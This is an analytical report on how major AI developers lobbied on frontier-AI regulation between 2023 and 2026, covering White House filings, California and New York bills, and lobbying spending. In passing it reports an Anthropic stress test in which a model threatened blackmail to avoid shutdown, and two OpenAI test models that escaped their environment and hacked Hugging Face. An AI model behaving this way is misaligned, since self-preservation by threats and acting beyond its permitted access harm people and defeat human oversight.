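| Meta | None quoted | China setting the standard | No export controls on open models, relief from state laws | Neither urgency (provisional) |
| Microsoft | None quoted | Rival states, deepfake fraud | Laws against deepfake fraud | Neither urgency (provisional) |

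The scores for Meta and Microsoft are provisional because they are based on extracts and summaries. Google's score is debatable because someone could read "progress toward" AGI as a claim that AGI is near.

None of the five companies showed risk urgency. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed the asymmetry, since only they pressed officials to act because transformative AI was close. Google, Meta and Microsoft argued mainly from competition with China and the need for electricity. The claim that the AI industry told the White House AGI was imminent and played down the danger is therefore true of OpenAI. It is half true of Anthropic, which described the danger plainly but left regulation for later, and doubtful for the other three.

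### The change since 2023

All three developers whose 2023 positions Wei and colleagues compared had moved away from mandatory oversight. OpenAI had gone from supporting licensing to proposing optional cooperation. Google, whose DeepMind lab had backed independent evaluation before release, now wanted evaluations to be voluntary. Amodei had asked for mandatory tests in 2023 even though the science of testing was immature, but less than two years later his company, Anthropic, treated the government's lack of testing capacity as a reason to wait.

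The danger was also closer by Amodei's own estimate. The two to three years in his Senate warning about biological attacks would end between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and Anthropic softened its request shortly before that period began.

OpenAI's filing is also evidence against the more charitable reading of its earlier lobbying, which is that the company wanted strict rules but only for future systems. If AGI was approaching, those systems were presumably approaching too. Yet OpenAI singled out state laws on frontier models for preemption and proposed no federal duty in their place. OpenAI could answer that a federal partnership has to come before federal rules, but its filing never mentions such rules as a later stage, while Anthropic's does.

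The White House published its plan in July 2025, and Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its filing. Anthropic also praised the plan's focus on infrastructure, federal adoption, safety testing and security coordination, in a statement that the White House reprinted in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). The overlap is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the plan, because so many respondents had asked for power lines and faster permits.

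### Counting the word "safety"

Platformer reported that the word "safety" appeared just once in each of the filings from OpenAI and Google and not at all in Meta's. In Anthropic's, it found the word only in connection with the AI Safety Institute. (The columnist disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.)

The count for Google is right. Its filing mentions "safety" once, in a request for research on "safety benchmarks". OpenAI's filing uses the word three times. One is in the name of the AI Safety Institute, which it suggests the government might "reimagine". The other two are in a single bullet that asks the government to represent American companies in bodies that set safety and security standards, and to encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth" policies on safety and security. Anthropic's filing also uses the word three times, twice in the names of government institutes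 and once in the title of an international report.

So OpenAI and Anthropic tie in the count, although only Anthropic reported that its own model was getting better at helping with biological weapons. The count excludes Anthropic's warning because Anthropic phrased it as a matter of national security. Platformer noticed this framing and compared the company to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter. OpenAI's total includes a bullet point whose main purpose was to keep foreign regulation light.

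References to biological weapons or CBRN are a better guide. Anthropic's filing has three, Google's has two and OpenAI's has one, and a careful reader would probably rank the filings in the same order. But word counts can't show the difference between "should be required to test" and "should be required to test, once the government is ready".

Describing danger as a national security problem can also change what a company asks for. If the danger is what an adversary might do with AI, the obvious remedies are export controls, secure laboratories and intelligence sharing, and Anthropic made its firmest requests in these areas. A duty on American developers follows more naturally from the possibility that an American model could itself be dangerous. Anthropic raised that possibility in discussing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but proposed only the conditional duty in response.

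### The Harvard study

Carvão and colleagues tried to describe all 10,068 comments. They read 45 closely, including those from 16 large technology companies, and used a language model to classify the full set. The model discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, and gave each of the remaining 9,583 up to two of six "worldviews". The three most relevant here are Accelerationists, who want speed and deregulation; Safety Advocates, who give priority to long-term and catastrophic risks; and National Security Hawks, who treat AI as a strategic asset. The others are Responsible AI Advocates, Open AI Innovators (who favour open-source models) and Public Interest AI.

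The large technology companies did not all agree. Carvão and colleagues described OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationist, and Microsoft, IBM and Intel as advocates of responsible AI through voluntary measures. They placed Anthropic among both the Safety Advocates and the National Security Hawks. Overall the industry favoured minimal regulation, and advocacy for safety was "largely absent", with Anthropic "a notable exception". (xAI is not among the 16 companies.)

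The study's reliability figures are weaker than they look. Before the main run, the researchers compared labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which agreed on about 99% of institution types and about 85% of worldviews. They then chose Gemini because it was much cheaper, and rewrote the instructions to deal with overlapping categories, so the agreement figures apply to an earlier version of the instructions. The two models could also have agreed on wrong labels, and the hand corrections Carvão and colleagues describe were to who sent a comment, not the worldview it expressed.

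A bigger problem is that a company could be labelled a National Security Hawk for answering the government's question, which was how to sustain American dominance. The researchers, who printed their instructions in full, told the model to apply that label if a comment emphasised American leadership in the context of international competition, including any framing about a global AI race or export controls. Biological weapons are missing from the example phrases for both the Hawk and Safety Advocate categories. The Hawk phrases include "adversary", "emerging threats" and "intelligence agencies", the Safety Advocate phrases include "existential harm" and "AI alignment", and "containment" is on both lists.

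A filing that warned that AI could help an adversary build a biological weapon and asked for compulsory tests before release would show risk urgency under the coding rule used here. Under the Harvard instructions, its vocabulary would favour the label National Security Hawk, which a request for more military AI would also get. Allowing a second label reduces this problem, because the model could add Safety Advocate, but the second label might equally be Accelerationist if the filing also asked for power stations. The small number of Safety Advocates is therefore poor evidence that companies rarely mentioned severe dangers. Google mentioned them twice, but Carvão and colleagues described it as a Responsible AI Advocate in one passage and an accelerationist in another.

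The close reading by Carvão and colleagues has errors in the other direction. They wrote that Anthropic advocated mandatory evaluations, and quoted its sentence on required testing but left out the second half, about equipping the government first. They also quoted Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", but the wording in the filing Anthropic posted is "significantly harm the entire export control regime". They counted Intel as a Safety Advocate largely because it recommended security features in hardware, which protect data and models from intruders but do little to make a dangerous model safer.

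The filings themselves support a narrower version of the study's conclusion. Anthropic was an exception in how plainly it described the danger and in raising the possibility of a testing duty. But like OpenAI and Google, it did not ask for one to be imposed immediately.

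## What did the companies do when particular bills came up?

A company's response to a bill is a better test of its risk urgency than its response to a consultation, because a bill specifies the duty, the enforcer and the start date. A company that says it wants rules has to decide whether it supports those particular rules. Its response can still mislead, because some objections are about bad drafting, and a company risks little by praising a bill once a governor has decided to sign it. The most useful evidence is therefore what a company said while the text could still change.

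### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, was close to what Altman had described to the US Senate in 2023. As passed in August 2024, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for "critical harm". The term mainly meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from an AI system doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

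From 2026 the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill therefore included two of Altman's three proposals in some form, outside audits and tests that could stop a release, but it did not create the licensing agency he had also proposed. Developers would instead have judged their own models, subject to lawsuits by the state's attorney general.

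OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. OpenAI (2024) argued that competitiveness and national security required that "regulation of frontier models be shaped and implemented at the federal level", and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, though OpenAI did object to state officials enforcing rules about weapons of mass destruction. It didn't object to the shutdown duty, the audits or the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases as such.

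The argument for federal action has some force, because the people who know most about biological weapons work for the federal government and much of what they know is secret. But OpenAI's examples of progress in Washington were weak. It wrote that members of Congress had introduced bills "to regulate frontier AI models", and named three that it supported. As OpenAI described them, none of the three would place a duty on developers. One would give congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would train workers.

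The more charitable reading of OpenAI's earlier lobbying is that it wanted strict rules for very powerful systems and light ones for ordinary products. This letter is some evidence against that reading, because SB 1047 was aimed at very powerful systems. OpenAI could still say that it wanted the same rules from Congress, but it didn't ask Congress for them in the letter.

Anthropic had earlier offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. They made many of the changes it wanted, including dropping a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowing the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had therefore helped to weaken the bill before it spoke in favour of the final version. It never asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, but on the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to him that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its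 costs", though it was not certain of this. It was still worried about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before harm occurred, and about short deadlines for reporting incidents.

The letter is stronger as a general statement about risk. Amodei, who signed it, warned that serious misuse in cyber and biology could come in as little as one to three years, and that "Congressional action simply will not occur in the necessary window of time". He called for public safety plans that outsiders could check, backed by tougher incentives such as liability for catastrophes. He put off only detailed technical mandates, for perhaps two to three years. Under the coding rule, this position counts as risk urgency. Less than seven months later, Anthropic told the White House to build testing capacity before deciding whether to require testing.

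Meta's objections were more specific than OpenAI's. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Meta's deputy chief privacy officer wrote to Wiener, the bill's author, in June 2024, accusing him of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of putting "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". According to GovTech, Meta also complained of "disproportionate obligations on model developers", because a developer could be liable for what someone else did with its model. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, answered that a company that imposes a severe risk on the public should be ready to take responsibility for it. The final text addressed part of the open-source complaint by requiring developers to shut down only the copies they control. It didn't fully address the complaint about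 standards, because it required developers to take "reasonable care" when the field had not settled what that meant.

Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. The Future of Life Institute summarises Google's argument as a warning that the safety rules would burden developers, stifle innovation and fragment regulation. xAI was the exception among the large developers. While the bill was pending, its chief executive, Elon Musk, posted on X that it was a tough call but that "California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill".

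Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but said any solution should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He convened a group of experts to provide that analysis.

### Altman's second testimony and the moratorium

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate again, this time before the Commerce Committee. He said requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. The licence he had proposed in 2023 was a form of approval before release. He might have reconciled the two positions by saying he wanted licences only above some capability threshold, but without a number for it, senators could not tell which models he still thought should need permission.

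Congress was then considering a budget bill to which Republicans had attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without creating a federal safety standard for frontier models. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, Broadband Breakfast reported.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium while it was pending. Amodei argued in the New York Times in June that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards, and the company lobbied against the measure, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also lists OpenAI, Google and Meta as supporters of preemption in 2025, but it relies largely on their March submissions to the White House. Those submissions don't show what each company told senators about the more extreme proposal of a ten-year ban with no federal standard attached.

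### California's SB 53 and the EU code

Newsom's experts reported in June 2025, and Wiener turned their advice into a narrower bill, SB 53. According to Anthropic's summary in *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, the bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and report on catastrophic risks before releasing powerful new models. They would also have to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, give it confidential summaries of risks from models they used internally, and protect whistleblowers. A developer that broke the commitments in its framework could face a fine.

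The July draft of SB 53 left out much of SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described the draft as a "light-touch approach" that prescribed no particular standards. A developer would have to disclose whether it could shut a model down, but would not need that ability. If a release posed a catastrophic risk, the developer would have to publish its reasons for going ahead, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden an unreasonably risky release. The committee proposed yearly outside audits from 2030, but Anthropic's later list of the bill's requirements does not include them.

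Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. It said it preferred federal rules, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also asked for greater detail about tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. This is risk urgency applied to an actual bill, but supporting the bill committed Anthropic to little change, because it acknowledged that it and many other developers already did most of what SB 53 would require. The law would stop such companies from quietly giving up those practices when competition got harder. Anthropic also criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, though a year earlier it had thought that bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

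On 11 August 2025, while legislators were still considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not name the bill. It asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if the developer signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU code of practice, or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency.

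Companies can voluntarily sign the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Although the code is backed by a law, signing it is weak evidence of risk urgency because the Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign.

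The federal option in OpenAI's letter had no such law behind it, since agreements with CAISI, the federal testing centre, are voluntary. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could therefore have satisfied a binding state law by making a voluntary agreement. Lehane reasonably pointed out that federal testers can examine classified matters that a state can't. That would justify sharing the work of testing, but it is a poor reason to excuse a developer from publishing its safety plan or reporting incidents, which a state can handle.

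In the letter, OpenAI also compared state AI rules to obstacles that might have slowed America's space race with the Soviet Union. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" that could slow innovation without making anyone safer. The letter described no severe danger from AI, though in July Altman had said publicly that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and that the world was not taking his company's warnings seriously. Eleven days before OpenAI sent the letter to Newsom, two New York legislators quoted Altman's warning in a press release, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), as a reason to pass their own bill.

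Several trade groups opposed SB 53 or demanded amendments. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction, but only after it had passed the legislature. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

### New York's RAISE Act

Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, the legislators who quoted Altman, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to write and follow a safety plan and to disclose serious incidents. It also prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million, according to *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. In that respect, it was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

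Anthropic did not endorse that version. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, criticised some key definitions as too broad or unclear and said the bill "represents a real risk to smaller companies". Bores said he had consulted OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting the bill and had removed some provisions as a result.

Google and Meta mostly acted through other groups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), to which both belong, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, and the AI Alliance, a group tied to Meta, told legislative leaders that the bill would effectively block frontier open-source releases in New York. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, had concentrated their New York lobbying money on bills like RAISE.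 Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, denied risk urgency outright, telling Hochul that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. That position can't be attributed to any one developer.

In December, Hochul crossed out the bill and proposed a text almost identical to SB 53, according to sources cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that she appeared to have agreed with legislators to remove the ban on risky releases in a later amendment. The maximum fine fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*.

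She signed the act on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump's executive order on state AI laws (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

OpenAI and Anthropic both voiced support at the signing. Lehane called the combination of the New York and California laws "a big step in the right direction", in a comment reprinted by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. But the New York law they were praising was much weaker than the bill legislators had passed in June.

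### Who took which position

In this table, a dash means that the company has no known position. "Preemption" means that the company asked for preemption in general but has no known statement on the moratorium itself.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | Oppose (letter to Wiener, 21 Aug 2024) | Seek amendment, then cautious support (letter to Newsom, 21 Aug 2024) | Oppose (letter to Wiener, 2024) | Oppose (letter to Wiener, June 2024) | Support (Musk's post on X, Aug 2024) |
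| Moratorium | Preemption (White House filing, March 2025) | Oppose (Amodei's article, June 2025) | Preemption (White House filing, March 2025) | Preemption (White House filing, March 2025) | – |
| EU code | Support (signed 2025) | Support (signed 2025) | Support (signed 2025) | Oppose (refused to sign, 2025) | Partial support (signed safety chapter, 2025) |
| SB 53 | Seek alternative compliance (letter to Newsom, 11 Aug 2025) | Support (endorsement before passage, 2025) | – | Qualified praise (statement after passage, 2025) | – |
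| RAISE | Support at signing (Lehane's comment, Dec 2025) | Criticism (Clark's remarks, June 2025), support at signing | Oppose through trade groups (2025) | Oppose through trade groups (2025) | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Says it supported (Lehane's post, Sept 2026) | – | – | – | – |

No company supported every measure. Meta came closest to consistent opposition and Anthropic to consistent support, although Anthropic was more willing to back disclosure requirements than bans on releasing models. This could reflect its objection to prescriptive mandates, a preference for rules it already follows, or both.

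### "OpenAI has supported"

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which calls for mandatory federal rules. Lehane claims that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and presents all three as frontier safety measures.

OpenAI supported SB 53 only after it became law. While the bill was pending, the company asked for a way to comply without following its terms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* both describe this as opposition, though Engadget wrongly dates it to 2024. That description is slightly too strong, since OpenAI's letter never mentioned the bill, but the company plainly did not support the bill at that stage.

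In August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to make SB 53 stricter. The previous month, two models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the law's reporting rules did not cover the incident. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". Its post, which Fortune (2026) also reported, presented the request as part of an effort to raise safety standards across the industry. Because OpenAI was asking for a new binding duty on itself, the request would count as risk urgency. But its proposed definition was narrow. An incident would be serious if a model could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information, so a model that escaped and only copied itself elsewhere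 might not count.

OpenAI's support for RAISE is on record only from the signing, after Hochul had replaced most of the bill's text. Lehane gives no date or document for his claim about SB 315, so it rests on his word. He concedes that OpenAI had failed to endorse some bills in the past and had reconsidered, but he was referring to four other California bills, which OpenAI endorsed that day. His post does not mention that OpenAI had also failed to endorse SB 53.

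### What the money shows

Critics of the industry often point to lobbying totals, which have risen quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google the biggest spenders. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*. OpenAI's spending had nearly doubled and Anthropic's had nearly tripled. (PYMNTS gives 2022 as the year of comparison, probably a slip for 2025.)

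The best-known count of AI lobbyists comes from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. For *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched lobbying disclosures filed with the House of Representatives for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 lobbyists reported working on at least one of these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The 2025 figure is 26% of all federal lobbyists.

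The 3,570 includes any lobbyist who mentioned AI at least once in a year, even if the rest of their work concerned taxes. Each lobbyist counts only once, however many clients they have, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted lobbyist-client pairs and found 6,110. About 82% of those pairs involved companies or their trade groups. The search would miss a filing that referred to data centres only as "energy infrastructure". Some of their figures are also inconsistent, with the growth in data-centre lobbying given as 449% in one passage and nearly 500% in another.

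Most of these lobbyists did not work for frontier developers. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91, Microsoft 63, Meta 55, Intuit 51 and Google 45. Tanglis and O'Grady list the 31 largest employers of AI lobbyists, each with at least 28, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. Some of the money came from opponents of the industry, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to stop AI companies from weakening copyright. It paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government.

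Disclosure forms show who lobbied, for whom, on what topic and roughly for how much, but not what the lobbyist said. If one company lobbied for the moratorium and another against it, both could write "preemption of state AI laws" on the form. The sums are also imprecise, because a firm that lobbies on AI and taxes for one client does not have to divide its fee between them. Bloomberg Government's total leaves out in-house lobbyists, and nobody has to disclose fees for strategic advice that doesn't count as lobbying. So Tanglis and O'Grady claim more than their data support when they say that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled" federal regulation. The forms show the surge, but not that it is why Congress passed no law. They also don't show whether Anthropic outspent OpenAI to get rules or to avoid them.

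Election spending is better evidence of purpose, because donors choose groups with declared aims. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife is among its biggest funders. It targeted Bores when he ran for Congress, while a bill he had chiefly sponsored was awaiting the governor's signature. Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

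When Lehane wrote that OpenAI had supported RAISE, he left out that its president, Brockman, had helped pay for a campaign against the bill's sponsor. Brockman's donations were his own, not OpenAI's, and he may have opposed the sponsor for reasons other than the bill.

### Was a federal standard on offer?

Companies that opposed state bills rejected the charge that they wanted no rules. They said that one national standard is still a standard, and that developers can't sensibly follow fifty different ones. The cost of conflicting laws is a fair concern. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, though these figures cover AI legislation in general. State laws on frontier safety varied much less, because New York ended up copying California. The group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is less useful, since it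 depends on CCIA's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

Anthropic also wanted federal rules, so wanting them is not by itself a way of playing down risk. One test of the reply is what the companies, or the politicians they agreed with, proposed in place of the state laws.

| Date | What would give way | Federal duty on developers in exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024, OpenAI on SB 1047 | A state bill with audits and a release ban | None in the three bills it endorsed |
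| March 2025, OpenAI to the White House | State rules on frontier model security | None, a voluntary partnership |
| May to July 2025, the moratorium | State AI laws for ten years | None |
| August 2025, OpenAI to Newsom | State requirements, for companies with other agreements | None, though the EU code was one option |
| December 2025, executive order | State laws that the Justice Department could defeat in court | None, and an order is not a statute |

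On this record, the reply fails for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. The company said it wanted federal regulation, but each time it asked for relief from state rules without specifying a federal duty to replace them. Google at least paired its March 2025 request for preemption with a request for a national framework, though it didn't say what the framework should contain. Politicians created the moratorium and the executive order, so those measures count against a company only to the extent that it supported them.

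Congress rarely acts without pressure, and companies facing fifty sets of rules would have pushed harder for a federal law. So although an honest supporter of federal rules might still have had a reason to ask for preemption first, this argument favours leaving the state laws in place until Congress passes something. Anthropic took that position on SB 53 in 2025, and OpenAI adopted it in September 2026, when Lehane wrote that states should "continue to move to fill the vacuum" until Congress acts. By then the White House had published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the FRONTIER Act had proposed federal duties alongside limits on state law.

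## Does one account fit every company?

The hypothesis that frontier developers stressed capability urgency and played down risk urgency doesn't fit every company. Anthropic usually didn't play down risk urgency, and Meta didn't stress capability urgency until 2026. OpenAI's record comes closest to this pattern in 2025 but doesn't fit it in 2023.

### Anthropic pressed both messages

In October 2024, soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months, or by about April 2026. Its evidence was the speed of recent progress. On SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems, the scores it cited rose from 1.96% to 49% in a year. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they rose from 38.8% to 77.3% in ten months, compared with 81.2% for human experts.

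Those tests measure how well models fix code and answer exam questions, and Anthropic inferred the weapons risk from them. It conceded that a frontier model still gave a would-be attacker relatively little help beyond what existing software and the internet offered, but said this extra help was growing rapidly.

Anthropic wanted the law to make developers publish their safety policies and risk evaluations of each new generation of models, with some way to check that these were accurate. It also wanted regulation to push companies towards good policies, because otherwise they "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". It was unsure how to do this, though regulators might list the dangers a policy must address or set the standards it must meet. Anthropic preferred a federal law, with state laws as a backstop if Congress was too slow.

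The post gives a timeline for the danger, not for the arrival of transformative AI. Amodei's 2023 testimony did the same and was coded as expressing both capability urgency and risk urgency, so the post should be coded the same way, although a stricter coder would record only risk urgency.

Anthropic's more hesitant White House filing followed five months later. A footnote to its conditional testing duty cites the October post, where an official could have found a firmer request. Most of Anthropic (2025) concerned other things. Semafor summarized its main suggestions as model security, chip controls and "build, baby, build". Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and proposed a national target of 50 extra gigawatts for AI by that year. It also proposed that the government find every task in which federal employees process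 text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it.

Amodei was more direct in his New York Times article of June 2025 against the moratorium on state AI laws. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes his forecast that AI systems "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years". He described a stress test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to reveal a user's affair unless he cancelled plans to shut it down and replace it. Amodei asked the White House and Congress to make developers adopt testing policies, publish them, and disclose what they did about the results. He didn't say who would enforce these rules, but the article still expresses urgency about both capabilities and risks.

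In July, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) turned this request into an outline for legislation. It would cover only the largest developers, perhaps those with about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. Each would have to publish a framework for assessing and reducing the risk of weapons of mass destruction and of models acting against their developers' intentions, certify that it was following the framework, and summarise its safety tests when it released a model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would also apply. The outline shows risk urgency without capability urgency, because Anthropic gave no date for powerful AI and acknowledged that "views differ" on whether and when models could be catastrophic.

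Later that month, Anthropic responded to the White House's AI Action Plan. It asked for more on transparency and said it still opposed stopping states from passing laws if the federal government failed to act. It gave more space to the H20, a chip whose sale to China the administration had just decided to allow. Anthropic argued that no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, which limits how much computing a model can use while answering.

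### Were Anthropic's requests too weak?

A developer that found its new model could help a novice make a pathogen could publish the finding, release the model anyway, and still comply with Anthropic's July 2025 outline, provided that its own framework allowed the release. Anthropic had pointed out this weakness in October 2024, but its 2025 outline kept the disclosure duties and dropped most of the pressure on quality. Anthropic argued that testing methods go out of date within months and that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive". Axios (2025) called such transparency mandates a "light-touch" approach.

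The outline also placed no limit on what a developer could build. A commenter on the forum LessWrong had made a similar complaint about the March filing, under an automatic repost of Anthropic's summary. The commenter argued that testing a system after it was built was not enough, and compared AI to a car, which needs seatbelts and perhaps a speed limit.

Anthropic replied in June 2026, when Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws, export controls and data collection "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". He said policymakers who looked only at current products saw something like a consumer app, and it was hard to persuade them that it needed more than a laissez-faire approach. He also argued that nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic had seen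 this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. He wrote that a fixed list of requirements could lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter little.

The argument from ignorance is the better of the two, because a company can revise its own policy much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The argument about what was possible is harder to accept in full, because California's legislature passed a bill banning unreasonably risky releases in 2024, though Newsom's veto supports Amodei's side. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had concluded that transparency was the right approach for that period, but his essay doesn't mention that in July 2023 he had asked the Senate for tests that models would have to pass. He lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws his company helped to pass, without mentioning that Anthropic's policy chief criticised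 the stronger version of it.

Anthropic called disclosure a "first step" in July 2025 but didn't say what should come next. Officials who judged the danger by what the company asked for would have underestimated how worried it was. By June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to block releases, so he was no longer arguing that disclosure was enough.

### Meta told senators that human-level AI was far off

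In September 2023 Meta sent two witnesses to the Senate in a week. Zuckerberg spoke on 13 September at the first AI Insight Forum. Senator Chuck Schumer organised the series of forums because he thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023). The first forum was closed to the public, but Meta published Zuckerberg's prepared remarks.

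In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), Zuckerberg named safety and access as the two defining issues. He said that Congress should engage with AI "to support innovation and safeguards", but that it was up to companies to build and release products responsibly. He did not ask for any legal duty or give a date for advanced AI. He said Meta would reconsider releasing its models openly if systems ever got close to superintelligence.

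Six days later, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) said that even the most powerful systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence". He noted that a child can readily learn to clear a table and fill a dishwasher, which no domestic robot could yet do. The dangers he mentioned were phishing scams and misinformation. He said there was an "urgent need" for governments to agree on common standards, and offered to work with regulators on transparency requirements. But he named no severe danger and did not say who should enforce any rules, and he praised the White House's voluntary commitments as a model for other governments.

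LeCun was no firmer when senators questioned him. In Hendrix's transcript, Senator Mark Warner asked how to give more people access to AI and still have guardrails. LeCun replied that AI would become a common platform like the internet, and that such platforms need to be open source. Senator Ron Wyden asked whether Meta could support his bill requiring companies to test their AI for harmful bias. LeCun agreed with its principles, said he didn't know the details, and offered to put Wyden in touch with colleagues.

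Meta pressed neither urgency at these meetings. If anything, LeCun gave senators a reason not to hurry. Meta's case doesn't show the asymmetry, and it isn't obviously a case of muting either, because someone who believes human-level AI is far away has no reason to ask for rules against it. LeCun held the same view outside the Senate. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "fear-mongering" and of trying to capture their regulators, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023).

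By August 2026 Zuckerberg's forecast had changed. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports his prediction that "everyone will soon have invention superpowers". He wanted the United States and its allies to build energy capacity faster, and officials to rethink their hostility to distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. He stressed the danger that a few companies or governments would control superintelligence. That danger may well be serious, but he asked for no binding rule against it. His essay is fairly good evidence of capability urgency, although he justified the energy request by competition with China as well as by AI's progress.

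Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something much more capable.

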